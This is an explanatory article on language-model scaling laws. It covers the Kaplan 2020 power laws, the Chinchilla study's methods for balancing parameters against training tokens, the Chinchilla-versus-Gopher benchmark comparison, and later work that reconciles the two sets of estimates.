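# Scaling laws, the Chinchilla result and sudden jumps in what language models can do

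## What scaling laws measure and what they claim

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the most practical conclusion from those laws and trained a model, Chinchilla, to test the revision. Developers rely on such formulas because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and use the curve to estimate how large the expensive model should be and how well it should predict text.

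The curves for prediction error are smooth. Scores on particular tasks, such as arithmetic, sometimes are not, and researchers disagree about why.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts text better. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used had 1.4 tokens per word. The number of tokens a model trains on is D.

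Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. A simple count gives a good estimate. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then needs a backward pass, a calculation of how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much, or four more operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. For GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

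C ≈ 6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

The 6ND estimate leaves out some of the work, mainly part of the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones, but this makes little difference to the total. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in more detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The formula also implies that, on a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the size of a model can train it on only half as many tokens.

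### From a probability to a loss

During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text runs "the kettle began to" and the next token is "boil". If the model gave "boil" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. At a probability of 0.25 the loss is 1.39, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

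The average of this number over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 for the right token (the geometric mean, e^−2).

### Power laws and the floor beneath them

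A power law is a relationship of the form y = ax^b. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one to the loss of models that had ample training text:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log L = constant − 0.076 log N, which is the equation of a straight line. A power law is therefore a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The exponent is the steepness of the line.

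A pure power law cannot hold forever. The formula above gives a loss of 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and heads towards zero after that, but no model can predict text perfectly, because writers have choices. The kettle might have begun to whistle. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trends would have to level off, since language has some entropy, meaning unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, accordingly added a constant when they fitted models of images, video and mathematics. They read the constant as the entropy of the data and the power-law part as the remaining gap between the model and the data. For language they could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the constant. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted one, in a formula that covers parameters and tokens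 together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited number of training tokens. The estimate of E is only as reliable as the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 nats, while Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues got 1.82 in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) when they refitted the formula to data they had recovered from one of the original graphs.

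The constant also affects the fitted exponents. When a law includes a floor, only the loss above the floor forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a straight line fitted to the total loss is too flat. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the constant can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

The table uses the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to illustrate returns to scale under a power law. Each step multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten, so compute rises a hundredfold.

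| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.713 | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.314 | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.138 | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.061 | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Each step removes about 56 percent of the loss that remains above the floor. In nats, though, each improvement is less than half the size of the one before, and it costs a hundred times the compute. (The rows for 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters are extrapolations, since the largest model behind the fit had about 16 billion.)

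Later improvements in loss can matter more than their size suggests. Henighan and colleagues took image models whose loss had nearly reached its floor and trained them further to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size, following its own power law, which suggests that the last small reductions in loss can carry a good deal of useful information. This result may not fully carry over to text.

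### The 2020 laws and the practice that followed

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported power-law learning curves in every domain it covered, with exponents that varied by application. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues went much further for language, training transformers that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one factor limited a model, the loss fell as a power of that factor, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute, provided the compute went to a model of the best size. Increasing one factor tenfold therefore cut the loss by about 16 percent for parameters, 20 percent for tokens and 11 percent for compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since changing its ratio of width to depth by a factor of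 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

They also found that larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text than small ones to reach a given loss. For a fixed budget, the best plan was to train a very large model and stop well before it finished learning, while its loss was still roughly 10 percent above its eventual level. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. (The exponents sum to 1 because C is proportional to N times D.) With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. With a hundred times the compute, the factors are 29 and 3.5. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. The exponent of 0.73 later proved too high. Pearce and Song (2024) argue in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that this was mostly because the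 study used small models and left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

Developers followed the advice. Brown and colleagues cited it as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical, and they trained all eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. That figure became something of a convention. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues listed Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) at 300 billion tokens each, Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) at 270 billion, and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) at 168 billion.

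Megatron-Turing NLG had more parameters and less training text than the 2020 laws implied were best for its compute. By the 6ND rule, training it took about 2.7 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Under the fitted exponents, that increase called for roughly twice as many parameters as GPT-3 and 30 percent more text. The model instead had three times as many parameters and 10 percent less text, which works out to about half a token per parameter.

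### How far the laws reach

A scaling law is a claim about the average loss on text similar to the training data, for one recipe. The recipe includes the type of network, the way of cutting text into tokens, the data and the training procedure. Because the loss depends on how text is cut into tokens, losses from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable. The trend can also hold on text less similar to the training data. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, the loss was somewhat higher than on the training distribution, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew.

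A scaling law is also fitted to a limited range of models, and it may not hold far beyond that range. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude with only small deviations, but Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, cite evidence that at very large model sizes the loss falls more slowly than the law predicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

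Researchers do not yet have a settled theory of why the laws hold, which would make long extrapolations safer. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that power laws in language itself, such as the steep fall in frequency from common words to rare ones, cannot fully explain the power law in the loss, though this is a popular explanation. They trained small transformers on random walks through a random network of points, data with no power law in it, and the loss still followed one. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have made perhaps the most concrete progress, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted the exponent for limited training text from two measurable properties of language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Their predictions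 matched experiments on two text collections but do not cover the exponent for parameters.

Scaling laws for loss don't predict how well a model will do on any one task, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a single skill may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 4 nats to 0.1 because it has learned to add. The average loss falls by only about 0.0004 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random starting point of a training run shifts the loss by about 0.02 nats, some fifty times as much. They warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in ability.

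In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. They compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the day's weather, which is much harder to forecast. The comparison explains how the loss can change smoothly while the score on one task jumps, but it doesn't explain why the addition score rose at the model sizes it did.

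This raises two questions. The first is how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between parameters and training tokens. The answer given in 2020 led to models trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The second question is whether a sudden jump in a task score, while the loss falls slowly, is consistent with the scaling law or reflects something about larger models that the law doesn't describe.

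## How the Chinchilla study balanced parameters against training tokens

A developer usually knows the training budget in advance, because it depends on how many chips are available and for how long. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore took compute as given and looked for the model size and number of training tokens with the lowest loss:

minimise L(N, D) subject to FLOP(N, D) = C

Since C is about 6ND, choosing the model size N for a fixed budget C also determines the number of tokens D. A very small model can train on a lot of text within the budget but has too few parameters to benefit from most of it, while a very large model uses up the budget after relatively little text. The best size, N_opt, lies between these extremes. The study examined how N_opt and the matching number of tokens, D_opt, grow with C.

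The Chinchilla team found the best balance of parameters and training tokens for many small compute budgets, then extrapolated to large ones. They did this in three ways, partly as a check, since each method relies on different assumptions about how loss varies with parameters and tokens.

### The training runs

The team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, each on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models in Kaplan and colleagues' study had fewer than 100 million. The training text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news articles and computer code. No run used the whole collection, so the models nearly always predicted text they had not seen before. The team could therefore use the training loss, smoothed to remove noise, to estimate the loss on unseen text.

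The result depends a good deal on the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It normally starts high and then falls, in these runs by a factor of ten along a cosine curve, and a model makes some of its progress near the end, when the rate is low. A run stopped halfway through its schedule therefore has a higher loss than the same model would have reached on a schedule designed to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run, so they matched the schedule to the length of each run. They argued that Kaplan and colleagues' use of a single schedule for every run had contributed to the earlier advice to use most additional compute for larger models.

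### Reading the optimum off the training curves

In the first method, Approach 1, the team trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, and the longest training schedule was 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute spent so far. On a shared graph, the small models have the lowest loss at low compute. As compute increases, their curves flatten and successively larger models have the lowest loss.

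The lower edge of this bundle of curves is the envelope, the lowest loss that any run achieved for a given amount of compute. The team picked 1,500 compute values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and noted for each one which run lay on the envelope, how large the model was and how many tokens it had processed. The power laws they fitted to those sizes and token counts both had an exponent of 0.50, so N_opt and D_opt each grow as the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text.

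Every point on the envelope came from the last 15 percent of a training run. This fits the finding about schedules, since a model is most efficient when its learning rate has nearly finished falling.

### IsoFLOP curves

Approach 2 addresses the question more directly. For each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters. At a budget of 10^21 FLOP, for instance, the 6ND rule gives about 167 billion training tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 56 billion for one with 3 billion, and 17 billion for one with 10 billion. Plotting the final loss against model size gives one IsoFLOP curve per budget, and each curve fell to a clear minimum and then rose.

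To find the bottom of a valley, the team fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of model size:

L = p(log N)² + q(log N) + r

The parabola's lowest point is at log N = −q/(2p), which gives an estimate of the best model size for each of the nine compute budgets. The slope of a straight line fitted to these estimates on logarithmic axes is the exponent for parameters, which was 0.49. The same method gave 0.51 for tokens. When the team repeatedly refitted the line to random subsets of the data, the middle 80 percent of the estimates of the parameter exponent ran from 0.46 to 0.53.

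This method uses far fewer data points than the envelope does, but each comes from a model that completed its schedule. It is also easy to repeat. The team ran smaller versions, with four budgets each, on two other datasets and got parameter exponents of 0.50 for C4, a set of filtered web pages, and 0.53 for GitHub code. Many developers have since adopted the method, including Meta and DeepSeek. However, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the parabola slightly misplaces the optimum when α and β differ.

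### Fitting a formula to every run

Approach 3 uses the final losses from both sets of experiments to fit the formula that covers parameters and tokens together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues justified the separate terms by splitting the loss above E into two parts. The first is the gap between an ideal predictor and the best possible transformer with N parameters, which depends only on N. The second is the gap between that transformer and the model that training produces after a limited number of steps on D tokens. They assumed that this second gap depends only on D, which is a simplification, though theoretical results on this kind of training gave it some support.

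Theory also suggested, as a rough guide, that for very simple networks the size term should shrink as 1/N^0.5 and the training term no faster than 1/D^0.5. The fitted exponents were lower, at α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The other fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

To get these numbers, the team compared the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed loss for every run and added up a penalty for each difference. They used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalizes larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few badly predicted runs can't dominate the fit. The threshold between small and large was 0.001, equivalent to an error of about 0.1 percent in the loss. With higher thresholds, the formula fitted the runs that used the least compute too closely and made poor predictions for larger runs that the team had held back. A search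 algorithm looked for the five values with the lowest total penalty. Because such a search can get stuck in a local minimum, the team started it from a grid of 4,500 guesses and kept the best result.

### Deriving the optimum

The formula gives the best split between parameters and tokens with a little calculus. A fixed budget means that D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves a function of N alone:

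L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N rises, the A term falls and the B term grows. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

With compute fixed, making the model 1 percent larger reduces the parameter term by about α percent. It also requires 1 percent fewer tokens, which increases the data term by about β percent. At the optimum, these two changes in the loss cancel out, and shifting compute toward either parameters or tokens makes the loss worse.

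Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives:

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponent for parameters has β, the data exponent, in its numerator because the parameter and data terms must stay in the same proportion as the budget grows. If β is the larger exponent, the data term shrinks quickly with each doubling of the text, so fewer doublings are needed to maintain that proportion and more of the new compute can go into parameters. If α is larger, most of the extra compute goes into text.

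Dividing one result by the other gives the number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt/N_opt = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

When α and β are equal, the exponent on compute is zero and the ratio is the same at every budget. Its value is then (B/A)^(1/α), which depends on the fitted coefficients, so equal exponents alone don't explain why it should be close to 20.

The study's fitted exponents are not quite equal. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in the paper's source file. With these, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by about 22 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. The table uses the same values to show the trade-off at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the study's figure for the training compute of Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model.

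| Parameters | Tokens the budget allows | Parameter term (nats) | Data term (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.165 | 0.082 | 1.940 |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.922 |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.959 |
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.035 | 0.305 | 2.033 |

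At Gopher's size, the shortage of text adds four times as much to the loss as the shortage of parameters does. The table also shows that a developer can miss the best size by a factor of nearly two with little effect on the loss. A model with 70 billion parameters has a predicted loss only about 0.003 nats above that of the 40-billion optimum. Gopher, which by this formula is seven times too large, has a predicted loss about 0.04 nats above the optimum for its compute.

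### What the three methods recommended

All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. Their estimates of the best model size for a particular budget differed more, as the projections for Gopher's compute show. The token counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues, except the one for the formula, which follows from the derivation above.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best model for Gopher's compute |
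|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |

All of these are far from the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for parameters. The team thought the formula favoured smaller models because the Huber loss gave less weight to the runs that used the least compute, which didn't fit the overall trend well. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the discrepancy to a search algorithm that stopped too early.

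The study also estimated how many tokens a model of a given size should be trained on to be compute-optimal. In this selection, the compute column gives the estimate from the envelope method.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens, envelope | Tokens, IsoFLOP | Tokens, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
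| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.9 × 10^24 | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |

The envelope column is the clearest source of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, since its ratio stays between 20 and 22 throughout. By the same column, a model of GPT-3's size needed about twelve times the text and compute that GPT-3 had. A model of Gopher's size would have been optimal only for a compute budget 17 times Gopher's.

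Hoffmann and colleagues describe the estimates from the three methods as similar. That is fair for the exponents and for small models, but less so for a model with a trillion parameters, where the formula gives more than four times as many tokens as the envelope. Small differences between fits grow large when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The projections for Gopher's compute budget suggested a model of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the upper end, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text, and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Like Gopher, it has 80 layers, but each is half as wide, which cuts the number of parameters to a quarter.

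Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) had trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens and tested it on a large set of tasks in *Scaling Language Models*, so most of the results needed for the comparison already existed. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 |
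| RACE-h (reading comprehension, high school) | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 35.5 | 28.2 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

The MMLU result attracted the most attention. Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and the benchmark's estimate for human experts is 89.8 percent. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best model would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that figure more than a year early, using no more compute than an existing model.

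Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were large on tests of knowledge and reading comprehension but very small on some tests of common sense. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored higher in 51 subjects, the same in two and lower in four: college mathematics (32.0 against 37.0), econometrics (38.6 against 43.0), moral scenarios (36.5 against 40.2) and formal logic (33.3 against 35.7). Some of these differences may be noise, since Gopher's lead in college mathematics amounts to five answers out of 100.

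Two of Chinchilla's losses to Gopher on BIG-bench are harder to dismiss. It scored 47.6 against 63.6 on interpreting ambiguous headlines, and 66.2 against 83.1 on detecting dark humour. It also did worse on mathematical induction (47.3 against 57.6) and on a task about logical arguments (56.2 against 59.1). Half of the eight tasks on which it fell behind involve mathematics or logic, areas where Rae and colleagues had found that larger models helped less. However, Chinchilla improved by about eight points each on the elementary and high-school mathematics sections of MMLU.

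Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a public collection of texts ranging from research papers to film subtitles. On the Pile's web pages, its average loss per byte was about 3 percent lower. The team treated these results with caution because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have trained on parts of the test material. They put more weight on benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought this was less of a concern. Although the loss fell only slightly, Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU's exam questions.

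Because Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also needs about a quarter of the compute to generate each token, and much less memory. These savings apply every time someone uses the model, which made the result attractive even to developers who cared little about the exact optimum.

A model trained with more compute can outperform a compute-optimal one. Google's PaLM, which came out soon after Chinchilla, had 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens, far from the ratio that the study recommended. PaLM used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla and beat it on a range of tasks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, wrote that their methods would have predicted this result. They estimated that the best use of PaLM's compute budget was a model with 140 billion parameters trained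 on 3 trillion tokens.

### What else differed between the two models

Besides size and training text, the most important difference between Gopher and Chinchilla was probably the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters in response to each measured error. Gopher used Adam, and Chinchilla used a variant called AdamW. In separate tests with models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave better final results, although it moved ahead only about 80 percent of the way through training.

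Gopher and Chinchilla also stored their parameters differently. Gopher kept them in a low-precision 16-bit format, and Rae and colleagues discovered afterwards that many updates had been too small to register. Some parameters therefore stayed the same over many steps, which hampered the model. For Chinchilla, the team kept a second copy of the parameters at higher precision for the updates. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's combination of optimiser and precision clearly beat Gopher's.

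Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in smaller ways. Its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, shared 94 percent of its vocabulary with Gopher's but skipped a clean-up step that simplifies unusual characters, which helped with mathematics and chemistry. The mix of training text shifted slightly towards books (30 percent, up from 27) and code (4 percent, up from 3) and away from web pages and Wikipedia. Chinchilla also took about 17 percent more compute than Gopher by the 6ND rule. The study's formula suggests that training Gopher on another 50 billion tokens to make up the difference would have closed about a fifth of the predicted gap in loss.

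The comparison therefore can't show how much of Chinchilla's lead came from the better balance of parameters and tokens. A smaller experiment in the same study gives cleaner evidence. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' laws put the optimal model size at 4.68 billion parameters, while the envelope method put it at 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. By the 6ND rule, it trained on about 60 billion tokens and the larger one on about 35 billion. The experiment is a fair test of whether a smaller model trained on more tokens does better, but it used less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's budget.

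Neither experiment shows that Chinchilla's size was the best. A model with 40 billion or 100 billion parameters might have done equally well or slightly better, but loss changes so little with model size near its minimum that it would take very careful measurements to tell.

### The limits that the study acknowledged

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no tests between those and their small models, because large runs were expensive. Gopher's training lasted 920 hours and used 4,096 of Google's specialised chips for much of that time. The largest IsoFLOP budget was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's, so the team extrapolated far beyond its small runs and checked the projections only once at large scale. The team also trained Chinchilla only once, so it could not measure how much the model's scores would have varied between runs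 of the same recipe.

The Chinchilla researchers also assumed that the best model size follows a power law in compute, but their data curved slightly on logarithmic axes. They divided the points on the envelope into thirds by compute and fitted a separate line to each. The differences between the lines' projections suggested that the best model for a very large compute budget may be even smaller than the study's main estimates indicated. Those estimates do not account for the curvature, so it also affects the projections for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

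The last limit is that the scaling runs stayed within a single pass over the data, and the team said their results might not hold beyond that. Chinchilla itself repeated some text because its training mix drew on some sources more heavily than others. It went through the main set of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. For a trillion-parameter model, the envelope method gives 21 trillion tokens, about nine times the roughly 2.35 trillion in the entire MassiveText collection. A developer following the advice at that scale would have to find far more text or repeat what was available.

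## How well the Chinchilla estimates have held up

Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the exponent for the best model size at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.50. Chinchilla's results favoured the lower figure but could not explain why two careful studies of similar networks had disagreed. Other researchers later found that some of the Chinchilla study's numbers were wrong, including constants that people were using in further calculations.

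### Why the 2020 and 2022 studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought their estimates differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues mainly because the earlier study used one learning rate schedule for every run. The schedule covered about 130 billion tokens, so after only 5 billion a model was still training at close to the maximum rate, and short runs looked less effective than they could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens.

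Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by roughly reproducing the 2020 experiment and then correcting it one step at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used web text from OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan and colleagues' data, and from the much larger RefinedWeb.

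They started from an exponent higher than 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.88 from their raw results, then lowered it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches. (A batch is the text a model processes before each update of its parameters.) Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate that does not decay. The final column gives the range of best ratios across the compute budgets tested.

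| Setup | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

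The largest correction concerns the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but in the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained, the final layer held 94 percent of the parameters they counted, compared with 8 percent in the largest. Leaving it out therefore made small models appear to use far less compute than they did.

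The next correction is to warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For runs with little compute, that was at least as long as the entire best training run. Small models had to train on extra text to get past the warmup, and after that the best number of tokens grew only slowly with compute. It therefore seemed that most additional compute should go to larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

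Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasised matching the learning-rate decay to each run, but this change only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser had a larger effect. With the 2020 study's batch of about 520,000 tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose batches from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, and adjusted the learning rate to match. They also had to make the optimiser average over more past updates when batches were small. The exponent on RefinedWeb was then 0.497 with a constant learning rate. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, about 23,000 times the largest budget in their fit, the trend gave a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

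Porian and colleagues found that learning rate decay still lowered the loss substantially, and by more as compute increased. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right to match their schedules to their runs, even though this doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Their explanation accounts for more of it if "schedule" includes warmup, which Porian and colleagues consider a possible reading but not the most likely one.

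Pearce and Song took a different route. They started from the Chinchilla formula and asked what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen if it were true. Most of the calculation depends on embedding parameters, the ones that represent the vocabulary. Their number grows in proportion to a network's width, while the number of other parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, Pearce and Song estimated:

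total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N excludes embedding parameters, as in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. A network with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 4.7 million embedding parameters, while one with 1 billion has only 47 million. In very small networks, the total parameter count therefore grows only as the cube root of N. This effectively replaces the exponent α in the loss formula with α/3, so the exponent for the best model size changes from β/(α+β) to β/(α/3+β). With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, it rises from 0.51 to 0.76.

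The 2020 study's models ranged from sizes at which embeddings matter a lot to sizes at which they matter little. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over the same range and fitted a power law to the best of them. They got an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters in total. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning rate schedule had much less effect. Moving from Kaplan and colleagues' schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a fall.

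How parameters are counted also helps explain a disagreement about how fast the loss falls as training compute, C, grows. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' fits, the loss falls as C^−0.057, while in the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss above its irreducible floor falls as C^−0.178. Pearce and Song recovered an exponent of about −0.07 from the Chinchilla formula by leaving out embeddings, using small models and dropping the constant for irreducible loss.

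Both papers trace much of the gap to vocabulary parameters in small models, find that the learning rate needs tuning, and get an exponent near 0.5 without learning-rate decay. Pearce and Song get roughly 0.73 from parameter counting and small scale alone, but Porian and colleagues also needed warmup and optimiser tuning to explain the gap, partly because they started from the raw exponent of 0.88. When they kept the tuned optimiser but restored the old parameter count and the long warmup, they got 0.72, which suggests that the 2020 study's batch-size correction had already dealt with much of the tuning problem.

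Porian and colleagues' evidence is stronger on the details, since their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's. Their runs were still much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues', and they tuned the optimiser on models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the results toward that ratio. They checked for this and thought the effect was small. All the problems they identified fade as models grow. The exponent of 0.73 was a fair summary of small models measured in a particular way, but developers wasted compute when they extrapolated it to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

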